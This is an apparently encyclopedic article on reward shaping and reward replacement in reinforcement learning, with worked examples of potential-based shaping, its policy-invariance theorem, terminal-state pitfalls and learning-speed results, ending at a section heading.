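# Reward shaping and reward replacement in reinforcement learning

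## What a reward function does and the ways to change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that bring a high total reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, steer stratospheric balloons and, more recently, answer questions in natural language. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, which is computed by a rule called the reward function. The agent learns whatever behaviour brings the most reward, so a designer who wants different behaviour, or the same behaviour sooner, can change the reward function. Reward shaping adds a second reward, for guidance, to the reward that defines the task, while reward replacement trains the agent on a different reward instead of the task reward.

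### One game, two rewards

Chess is an example of a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the position on the board, and an action is a legal move. The environment is everything the agent does not control, including the opponent, whose reply produces the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each position. The task reward, R, is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end.

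What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that it collects from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a win forty moves away is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, of its full value. At γ = 0.9 it is worth less than 0.02, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives a common rule of thumb that the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about a hundred at γ = 0.99.

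The Q-value of a move is the expected return from playing it and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that giving up the queen forces checkmate two moves later, while a quiet move wins only after forty. With γ = 0.99, the sacrifice has a Q-value of 0.98 and the quiet move 0.67, although neither brings an immediate reward. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. An agent that knew the Q-values of optimal play could follow such a policy by picking the move with the highest Q-value each time, without looking further ahead.

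Suppose the designer instead rewards the agent for capturing pieces, using the values in beginners' books: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook, and nine for a queen. Checkmate earns nothing. If the agent can either checkmate immediately or take an undefended rook and continue the game, the optimal policy under this reward takes the rook, which earns five points and leaves the agent free to capture more pieces. The same policy will lose a game if doing so lets it capture more.

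Captures are a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Roy describes them as rewards that often go along with winning and can guide the agent towards it. This holds in most games between people who are trying to win, but may not when an agent optimises the captures themselves. Reward hacking is collecting more of the training reward in a way that fails the intended task.

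### Why not just pay for winning?

A point at the end of the game is a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. Sparse rewards are easy to state but hard to learn from. A beginner that moves at random against a competent opponent loses every game, so every return is −1 and the agent has no basis for preferring one move over another. It has to win by chance before it can learn from a win, which is the problem of exploration. Playing against itself helps, since one of two equally bad players sometimes wins. The agent then faces the problem of credit assignment, because after winning a game of sixty moves it has only a single number from which to work out which moves contributed to the win.

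In the fighting-game experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the winner of each round received +1 and the loser −1, and the baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from this sparse reward. The experimenters still measured success by win rate, but trained on a denser reward that combined a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage taken with a bonus for winning and a penalty for losing.

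Exploration and credit assignment usually come together, and it is not obvious which of them does the harm. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, pulled them apart in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and collects most of its reward only if it ends up close to a target. Shrinking the target makes good actions rarer. Adding time steps makes credit harder to assign. When the agent starts far off, the time it needs to learn grows roughly as

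e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the distance between its first endpoint and the target, in units of the target's effective width. Starting five widths away instead of four makes learning more than fifty times slower. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps hardly matters by comparison: the agent learns to hit the target just as soon, and then spends a further, fairly short phase straightening its path.

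That is a reason to worry about exploration first, but the model makes credit assignment easier than it is in chess. Each time step has its own parameters, and the mathematics assumes so many episodes and such small updates that the noise in the learning signal averages out. In chess, that noise is much of the difficulty, because a brilliant move in a lost game receives the same −1 as the blunder that lost it.

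### Four ways to change the signal

Captures and damage points are two attempts at the same repair, and other attempts look quite different. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that adjust the reward during training and sorts them into four classes by what happens to R. The classes are the review's own and "not standard terminology", and other papers use "shaping" for nearly all of them. The review defines them for rewards that change during training, but the same division works for rewards that a designer fixes in advance.

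The designer can add a shaping term F to the reward R. The agent then learns from R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone. For example, a chess agent might receive one point for winning plus a hundredth of a point for each pawn's worth of material it captures.

Or the designer can replace R. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small language models to find the best move in chess puzzles. The natural reward is 1 for the move in the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other. In the replacement version the model instead received a score between 0 and 1 from a separate chess network, its estimate of the chance of winning after the move. A second-best move now earned something. The solution no longer entered that part of the reward at all, though the experimenters went on counting solved puzzles to see how well training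 had worked. (Small payments for correct formatting and for answering in English were the same in both versions.)

A third possibility is to move the task's own reward around. Redistribution spreads an episode's total reward over its steps without changing the total. For example, a single score for a language model's whole answer can be split into many small scores for its words or word fragments. Relabelling changes the goal that a step is judged against. If a robot was supposed to push a block to the left corner but pushed it to the right corner, the designer can store the attempt as a successful example of pushing a block to the right corner. Bahrpeyma puts both methods in one class but points out that relabelling, unlike redistribution, does not in general keep the original total.

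Finally, the designer can leave the reward alone and guide the agent in another way. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) adds a second training objective to AlphaZero, a method that learns board games by playing itself and searching ahead, and that receives only the result of each game. The added objective pushes the network's choice of moves towards those of a perfect solver, while wins and losses count as before. *Learning to Play Chess* describes a much older example, the chess program KnightCap. Its programmers put piece values into its initial evaluation function, set every other coefficient to zero, and let it learn from games on internet chess servers. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. That gain reflects the whole learning process, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the piece values, but the example shows that a designer can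 supply such knowledge outside the reward.

### When is a replacement really an addition?

The division between adding and replacing looks firmer than it is. Take any replacement reward R′. Then

R′ = R + (R′ − R)

and the bracket is a perfectly good shaping term. By this piece of algebra every replacement is an addition, and a theorem about additions ought to cover everything.

A reward written as R + F does not necessarily preserve the original reward R, because F can cancel it. For example, a chess reward that gives points only for captures can be written this way if F equals the capture points minus R. At checkmate, R gives +1 for the win, and F includes a −1 that cancels it. The formula contains R, but the agent receives only the capture points, so it is necessary to check whether R still affects the total.

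Keeping R in the sum does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same either. The chess agent described earlier gets a full point for winning and a hundredth of a point for each point of captured material. The opponent's starting army, excluding the king, is worth 39 points, so without promoted pawns, and ignoring discounting, captures can add at most 0.39, and a certain win still beats a certain draw. But most chess moves have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one move has an expected result of 0.60, and another has an expected result of 0.55 but brings nine more points of captures by the end of the game. The first is better under R, but under R + F the extra captures raise the second to 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64, so the optimal policy changes. If the agent earned a whole point for each point of material instead of a hundredth, the reward for winning would still be in the sum, but it would be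 one point against a possible 39, and the agent would behave much as if R were gone.

The fighting-game reward in *Reinforcement Learning* falls somewhere between reward shaping and reward replacement. Its designers introduced it as a new reward for training, but it includes a bonus for winning, so it could equally be called the old reward with damage points added. They intended the player with the higher win rate to also have the higher expected reward. They also mention that a user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights. If so, the damage points affect how the agent fights as well as how quickly it learns to win.

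Whether every optimal policy stays optimal depends on the form of the difference R′ − R. The best-known form that guarantees this is potential-based shaping, which adds reward when the agent reaches promising states and subtracts it again when the agent leaves them. Other differences, like the flat reward for captures, carry no such guarantee. Bahrpeyma therefore restricts the guarantees to the additive class and allows them for a replacement only where someone has built an explicit link between the substitute and R. Often nobody can build one, because R′ − R can't be computed without R. For a task such as writing a helpful answer, there may be no formula for R, only people's judgements and perhaps a reward model, a network trained to predict them.

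### Three questions that come apart

Asking whether a changed reward "works" combines three separate questions: does the optimal policy change, does the agent learn faster, and how does an agent that never becomes optimal behave?

A proof can settle whether changing the reward changes the optimal policy, because the question concerns a perfect maximiser. The arithmetic with 0.60 and 0.64 answered it for one reward without any training run. Bahrpeyma finds established answers to this question but much less developed theory on learning speed. Proving that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't show whether learning becomes faster or slower.

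Experiments are needed to determine how a reward affects learning speed, and faster learning need not bring any other improvement. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. A sparse reward gave −1 for each step and +100 on arrival, while a dense reward also depended on the direction and size of the agent's turns. Over five training runs, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same performance by the end. Had training stopped halfway, the dense reward would have appeared to produce a better agent.

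The last question is the one that matters for any agent in use, and answering the other two doesn't answer it. Under a plain win-or-loss reward, the optimal policy in a board game is perfect play. Kong and colleagues checked AlphaZero against exact solvers in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid. It played Connect Four strongly, choosing a best move 78.5% of the time, compared with 61% and 47% on the two rectangular Chomp boards. In each of the three settings, it made at least one mistake in every one of 60 games. When the solver's moves were added as an extra training objective, it played all 60 games without a mistake on the larger Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller. In Connect Four, it chose a best move 85% of the time but still played no perfect game. The agent that made no mistakes in its games on the larger Chomp board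 still missed the best move in 6 of 35 positions that the experimenters had reached by random play. The extra objective brought the learner closer to the optimal policy without changing the reward or that policy, but it required a perfect solver, which few tasks have.

In the chess puzzle experiment of Hwang and colleagues, replacing the reward barely changed the optimum. The chess network that supplied the new reward solves 95.4% of such puzzles itself, so the move it scores highest is nearly always the one the original reward counted as correct. The new reward improved learning, usually by a good deal. With the original all-or-nothing reward, two of the three models failed completely. But every model stalled at 25 to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 60 to 80% for human experts. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what the models knew before training, which a better reward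 could not fill. When asked for the position after a short sequence of legal moves, none of the models ever answered correctly.

Even the gain in learning may not carry over to a similar experiment. *ChessArena* (2025), which also trained a language model to choose chess moves, found that a continuous score for move quality worked significantly worse than a discrete reward. Both papers found that rewarding only the top move works poorly, and in *ChessArena* training under that reward quickly collapsed. The papers used different models, data and scores, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences determines whether partial credit helps.

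If the designer cares only about the final agent, the best training reward need not be R. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* poses the optimal reward problem, which is to choose the agent's reward so that the resulting behaviour earns as much of the designer's reward as possible. A reward with the wrong optimal policy could be the best choice if the learner is too weak to find that policy and picks up useful habits on the way. But a stronger learner given the same reward may well find the wrong policy. Roy notes that designing rewards seems to get harder as the algorithms get more capable.

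## Theory of adding a term to the reward

A designer who expects a strong learner needs to know which changes to the reward can never make a wrong policy optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) answers this for terms added to the task reward. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the optimal policies are exactly those that were optimal under the task reward. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published a similar result in 1975 as the "transformation method". The 1999 paper added a partial converse, which shows that terms of this form are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

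### A corridor with a bonus in it

Suppose an agent moves through three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. At each step it moves one room forward or back, but trying to move back from A leaves it in A. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, going straight from A to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

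To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, with no charge for stepping back. An agent at C can now finish for 10 + 3 = 13. It can also step back to B for nothing, step forward again for 3, and go on like that forever:

0.9 × 3 + 0.9³ × 3 + 0.9⁵ × 3 + … = 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.21

Under the optimal policy, the agent therefore walks to C and never enters the goal. The same kind of bonus once made a simulated bicycle ride in circles. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the general result. If a bonus rewards every increase in some measure of progress but doesn't penalise decreases, then any loop on which the measure varies yields a positive bonus, and the agent can repeat the loop. In the paper's small grid worlds, going back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal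 gave at most 1.

The bonus is missing a charge for going back. Potential-based shaping supplies it by computing every added reward from the potentials of the two states involved:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let the potential Φ be 3 at A, 6 at B, 9 at C and 0 at the goal. The added term is positive when the agent moves to a room with a higher potential, negative when it moves back, and −9 when it enters the goal from C.

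| Move | Task reward | Uncharged bonus | Potential-based F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 |
| C to goal | 10 | 3 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3 |

If the agent goes straight from A, its shaping terms add up to 2.4 + 0.9 × 2.1 − 0.81 × 9 = −3. With the 8.1 from the task reward, its return is 5.1. If it walks to C and then goes back and forth forever, it never receives the task reward, and the shaping terms again add up to −3. Finishing therefore returns 8.1 more than looping, the same difference as without shaping.

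### Why the ranking of policies survives

It is no accident that both totals came to −3, which is −Φ(A). Follow any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and write out the discounted sum of the added terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplied out, the sum contains γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same goes for γ²Φ(s₂) and for every later state except the last. After T steps the only survivors are

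γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γᵀ goes to 0 as T grows, and so does the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), as long as the potentials are bounded. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, the leftover term is 0. In both cases the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took.

Nothing in this argument depends on the policy. Random events may send the agent down many different paths, but each of them carries the same −Φ(s₀), so the average does too. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best is still best. The same holds for single actions:

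Q under R + F = Q under R − Φ(s)

The value of every action available in state s drops by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions and the gaps between their values are unchanged. The result therefore applies to imperfect agents as well. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best possible return under R + F also falls 0.5 short under R.

The original proof, presented in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, starts instead from the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(next state) on the right. The terms γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) make up F, so the result is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Since that equation has only one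 solution when γ is below 1, Q − Φ must be the optimal Q-value of the shaped task.

The path-by-path version also applies when the agent can't see the whole state. The 1999 theorem concerns policies that choose an action for each state, but the agents in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids saw only the few squares in front of them. The added terms cancel along every path whatever the agent can see, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar could extend the guarantee to policies based on a partial view. The designer can even compute Φ from a map that the agent never gets.

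The γ in F must be the discount factor the agent itself uses, a condition that *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states explicitly. Suppose the designer doubles the corridor's potentials to 6, 12 and 18 and adds the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward, while the agent still discounts at 0.9. Finishing from C now yields 10 − 18 = −8. Stepping back from C yields −6, and stepping forward again yields 6 one step later, which is discounted to 5.4. Each round trip therefore loses 0.6, and repeating it forever yields −0.6/(1 − 0.9²), or about −3.16. This is better than −8, so the agent loops again. With the agent's γ in F, looping forever from C would yield −18, which is worse than finishing.

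### Does it have to be a potential?

According to the converse in the 1999 paper, for any added term F that does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and task reward R for which R + F makes a wrong policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no guarantee that such a term is safe, but the term need not do harm in every task.

The condition can be derived by comparing two routes to the end of an episode. Suppose an agent in state s can end the episode at once, or go to s′ and end it from there. The bonus is F(s, end) on the direct route and F(s, s′) + γF(s′, end) on the detour. If these differ, some task reward R favours the route with the smaller bonus by less than the difference, so R + F favours the wrong route. A term that is safe for every task reward must therefore make the two bonuses equal for every s and s′. Defining Φ(s)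 = −F(s, end) turns this equality into F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A bonus that differs between two actions with the same result is unsafe for a similar reason.

In the corridor, an uncharged bonus of 2 instead of 3 would have been harmless. Finishing from C would be worth 12 and looping 1.8/0.19 ≈ 9.5, so the agent would finish. But this depends on the particular numbers. At γ = 0.99, the same loop is worth about 99.5, and the agent never finishes. The designer has to know the task well enough to do this calculation, and nobody knows most tasks worth training an agent for that well.

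In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extended the converse, showing that potentials remain the only safe additive form even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from state to state. Other forms are safe under stronger assumptions. Bahrpeyma describes several, mostly designed to make novelty bonuses safe, and each restricts the bonus, the kind of task or the learner. Potentials can also depend on both the state and the action, but then changing the reward alone is not enough, because the agent has to take the potential into account when it chooses its action.

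### The same term on its own

Any replacement reward can be written as an addition to the task reward, but the corridor shows why a theorem about additions gives little assurance about replacements. If F keeps the potentials 3, 6 and 9 and the task reward is dropped, every policy starting from A returns −3. This includes going straight to the goal, going back and forth between B and C forever, and walking into the wall at A, which costs 0.3 at every step and 0.3/0.1 = 3 in total. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent has nothing to learn.

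Because F doesn't favor any policy over another, adding it to R is harmless, but replacing R with it removes all information about which policy is better. An agent trained on F alone may still appear to learn something if it looks only one step ahead, since moving from A to B gives a reward of 2.4 and moving from B to C gives 2.1. At C, however, entering the goal gives −9 and stepping back gives −3.6, so the agent turns back.

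### Where the episode ends

So far the goal has had a potential of 0. The guarantee depends on this choice, and a wrong value can break it even though the formula for F looks the same.

Replace the wall behind A with a second exit that pays 7. An agent at A can take the 7 immediately or walk to the far goal for a discounted 8.1, so the far goal is better. Suppose the designer reasons that exits are good places to be and sets Φ = 12 at both of them. The near exit is now worth

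7 + 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 14.8

and the walk to the far goal is worth

8.1 + 0.9³ × 12 − 3 ≈ 13.85

The shaped reward gives the wrong exit the higher value. With Φ = 0 at both exits, the values would have been 4 and 5.1, which is the right order. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) reverses this order because it is 10.8 after one step and only 8.75 after three. Giving both exits the same potential, 12, doesn't help, because the potential is discounted less when the agent leaves sooner.

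The proof for endless paths does not rule this out, because in an endless process the agent would stay at the exit. Each further step there would add 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2 to the reward, and the discounted sum of these terms would be −12, which would cancel what the agent received on arrival. If the program ends the episode at the exit, the agent never receives these negative terms.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found the problem in a starker example, where one state has two exits. One exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Shaping reverses the right choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem one state back, where the potentials may differ just as much. Setting the potential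 to 0 at whatever state the path stops in does work, and the state may keep its ordinary potential when the agent only passes through. Ng, Harada and Russell had required that there be no shaping reward for actions taken from a goal, which isn't enough, because the goal's potential also enters the reward for the step that leads there. The problem doesn't appear with a single goal and no discounting, as in Klassen's illustration, where the goal has a potential of 9.

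Time limits are a harder case. Grześ treats a state in which time runs out like any other terminal state, so its potential must be 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential there. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the shaping term left in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential, and the difference in return between two policies can change by at most twice that. If the deadline is part of the task, Grześ's rule is exact. If the deadline is only a convenient point to restart the simulator, treating the last state as unfinished makes sense, but with a limit of 20 steps the leftover term would be 82% of the potential, which is too large to ignore.

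### What the agent is paid along the way

The guarantee is about whole episodes. A learner, however, adjusts its policy after single steps or short stretches of them, and there the details of Φ show. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the added reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(next) − Φ(current)] − (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The bracketed term rewards progress. The remaining term depends only on the state where the agent ends up, and it applies even if the agent hasn't moved. With potentials of 3, 6 and 9, this remaining term is a small penalty, which is why walking into the wall at A reduces the reward by 0.3.

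Many designers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, which makes it negative. If we subtract 9 from the corridor's potentials, A, B and C have −6, −3 and 0, and the goal stays at 0. Walking into the wall at A then earns 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 every time. The theorem still holds, because doing so forever returns 6 and going straight to the goal returns 8.1 + 6 = 14.1, so the gap is still 8.1. But an agent that has not yet found the goal is now rewarded for standing still. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, an agent that stayed near the start until the episode timed out would collect up to 3.24 in undiscounted shaping reward, against about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps. This matters for PPO, the widely used learning algorithm they trained with, because it works from sums over short horizons and their set-up also rescaled the rewards.

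Negative potentials cause a worse problem when an episode can end in failure. One of the grids contains a line of lava that kills the agent. Since every terminal state must have potential 0, stepping into the lava raises the potential just as reaching the goal does. When Φ is based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava halfway along the route earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. However, an agent early in training hasn't yet learned these totals, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that it would die more often.

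Raising all the potentials by a constant c removes the reward for standing still. It lowers the reward by c(1 − γ) on every ordinary step and by c on the final step, which weakens the signal at the goal. For example, adding 6 to the corridor's original potentials makes them 9, 12 and 15. Entering the goal from C then gives a reward of 10 − 15 = −5, while stepping back to B gives −4.2. Entering the goal is still right, because an agent that steps back will receive further negative rewards, but the immediate rewards now favor stepping back. The theorem applies equally to all these versions, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which such a shift measurably affected learning.

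### A head start in disguise

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a simple kind of learner, a potential has exactly the same effect as changing the learner's initial Q-values.

The learner in question is Q-learning with a table, which stores an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

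reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − (current estimate)

One agent receives F and starts with every estimate at 0, while another receives no F and starts with each estimate equal to the potential of its state. When both go from A to B, the shaped agent's error is 2.4 + 0 − 0 = 2.4. The other agent's estimates are 3 at A and 6 at B, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. Both tables change by the same amount and still differ by exactly Φ in each state, so the errors remain equal as long as the two agents share the same experiences.

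A learner with potential-based shaping and one with Φ added to its starting values instead will have the same experiences, given the same random choices, if they pick actions by comparing the estimates within a state. Φ adds the same amount to the estimate for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This covers the usual rules, including taking the action with the highest estimate and sometimes taking a random one instead. For learners that store their estimates in a table, Wiewiora therefore advises designers to set the starting values instead of changing the reward.

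The equivalence also explains which potentials are good. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of each state, the learner in effect starts with the correct values. In the corridor those values are 8.1, 9 and 10. With them, every correct move gives a total reward of 0, while stepping back gives −1.71 from B and −1.9 from C, so an agent could find the optimal policy by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid in which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a task with flags to collect in order, they estimated each state's value from the number of flags already collected.

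Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high keep this number polynomial. High estimates help because untried actions look attractive until the agent tries them. When the estimates are stored in a table, adding a constant to Φ is the same as raising every starting estimate by that constant. This is one reason why a change that does not affect the optimal policy can still affect learning.

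The equivalence is looser for neural networks. A designer can't simply write Φ into a network's starting values, because the network computes all its estimates from shared weights, and each update changes many estimates together. Wiewiora left continuous states as an open problem and thought that shaping might still be useful there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derived a related identity for methods that train a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. If the critic's estimate with shaping is lower than its estimate without shaping by exactly Φ, the error signal is the same in both cases. This requires a potential of 0 at terminal states, correct treatment of the time limit and rewards that aren't rescaled. The critic must also learn the difference between value and potential, which may be hard when Φ depends on a position that isn't in the critic's input.

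### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve Φ as training goes on, perhaps using the agent's own estimates. The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential, and before 2012 some researchers believed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

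The sum cancels as before because the same number is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. Each policy's return shifts by the starting state's initial potential.

The times in that formula are essential. Suppose the potential of C drops from 9 to 6 while the agent is there. Entering C added 9 to the agent's reward, so leaving must subtract 9. If the program looks up the new value and subtracts only 6, the agent keeps an extra 3, and an agent that can anticipate such drops has a new way to gain reward by going in a loop. The potentials must also stay bounded if the task never ends, and the potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops.

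Many modern learners store old steps and train on them again, so it is easy to compute the potentials at the wrong time. Bahrpeyma notes that if the learner recomputes the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both from the current Φ gives a valid fixed-potential reward for that moment, but the learner then faces a sequence of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not establish how well it learns from them. When Φ depends on something inside the learner, such as its value estimates, Bahrpeyma says the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates, and warns against claiming it for the original task.

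Devlin and Kudenko tested the proof under bad conditions, using a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program drew a new random potential for it between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The potentials never converged in either version. Averaged over 100 runs, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. One maze with a table of Q-values is a small test, but it is a good illustration of what the theorem covers, since the shaping only hindered learning and still did not change the final policy.

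Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no choice of starting values can reproduce shaping with a potential Φ that changes during training, because the later changes are not in the table when training begins. A changing potential can therefore influence exploration throughout training.

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game with a safe payoff of 5, a payoff of 10 if two agents coordinate and a loss of 10 if they fail to. Agents without shaping learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials coordinated more often, and they never settled on the losing combination, even when the potentials favoured it.

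### How much faster?

The theorem does not limit how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, warns that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Proving that a good Φ helps is harder, because its effect depends on how the learner explores as well as on the reward.

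Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, defined the reward horizon, H, as the number of decisions an agent has to look ahead to identify its best next action from the rewards. More exactly, a task has reward horizon H if two conditions hold in every state that the optimal policy visits. Solving the task for only the next H steps must give the right first action, and the rewards over those steps must not be too noisy compared with the gap between the best plan and the alternatives.

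Under the corridor's task reward, an agent at A sees no difference between its actions until it tries three-step plans, of which there are 2³ = 8. In a corridor of 20 rooms, there would be about a million plans. With potentials of 3, 6 and 9, looking one step ahead is enough in every room, because moving forward gives a reward of 2.4 at A, 2.1 at B and 1 in total at C, while moving back always gives a negative reward. With the shifted potentials of 9, 12 and 15, looking one step ahead is no longer enough, because at C it favours turning back. Both sets of potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they differ in how much work the agent must do to find it.

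Laud and DeJong turned this into a bound on the number of episodes needed by an algorithm they designed for the purpose. In an unfamiliar state, the algorithm tries every plan of length H equally often until one first action is clearly best. It then marks the state as known, always takes that action there, and moves on to the states it reaches next. It stops after enough consecutive episodes without an unknown state. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit. It does not depend on how many other states exist. Shortening the reward horizon can therefore greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, at least for this algorithm.

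To see whether an ordinary learner benefits too, they trained a simulated two-legged walker by Q-learning, with a shaping reward that had already proved successful. The walker took 1,400 episodes to reach an average distance of 11 metres when it received the shaping reward after every action, 2,700 when it received the average after every 5 actions, 4,500 when it received the average after every 15, and 7,000 with no shaping reward. The theory predicts this order. But because the walker received the average for each interval rather than the sum, a longer delay also meant less shaping reward in total, so the test doesn't separate the effects of delay and size.

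The reward horizon describes a reward that is already accurate. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied how much a rough hint helps learning. Their hint is an estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value V*, which may be inaccurate as long as V* ≤ βṼ in every state for a known factor β. They measured learning by regret, the total return the agent loses while learning compared with optimal play.

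The algorithm uses the hint to guide exploration instead of adding it to the reward as R + F. It builds on a method that explores by optimism, giving rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks with each attempt. The hint scales this bonus, so that the agent spends less effort on states that cannot be worth much, and caps the agent's optimistic estimate of each state's value at βṼ. Suppose carrying on from a junction is worth 8, and a side door gives no reward itself and leads to a room whose value is capped at 4. After a few visits the agent can stop trying the door, and it never has to explore whatever lies beyond it.

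States that the agent can reach only through such doors drop out of the main part of the regret bound. That part grows with

√(N × number of actions × T)

where T is the number of episodes and N counts only the states that the hint could not rule out. Without a hint, N would be every state there is. The doors themselves still cost something, but that cost grows only with the logarithm of T. The bound also replaces one factor of the episode's length with βṼ at its largest, which is a further saving if most episodes earn little.

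How much this saves depends on the layout. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, an agent benefited greatly when it started in the middle of a double corridor, with the goal on one side and many useless states on the other. It benefited much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Small errors in the hint made little difference, but very large values of β slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The simulated hints were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, and a designer's guesses might have worse errors. The algorithm can choose β from a list of candidates during training, but at least one candidate has to be large enough. If βṼ falls below the true value of a state on the best path, the cap can make the agent abandon that path, whereas a potential-based term leaves it optimal however bad the potentials are.

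## Theory of replacing the reward

Only potential-based terms are safe in every environment, but a designer who replaces the reward usually needs it to work in only one. Some rewards that would fail elsewhere still produce the intended behaviour there. Which rewards work depends on how much of the task reward R the replacement R′ has to preserve. If the learner is certain to find an optimal policy, R′ only has to keep the same policies optimal. If the learner may end with a suboptimal policy, it is safer for R′ to rank all policies in the same order as R.

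### The same ranking or only the same winner

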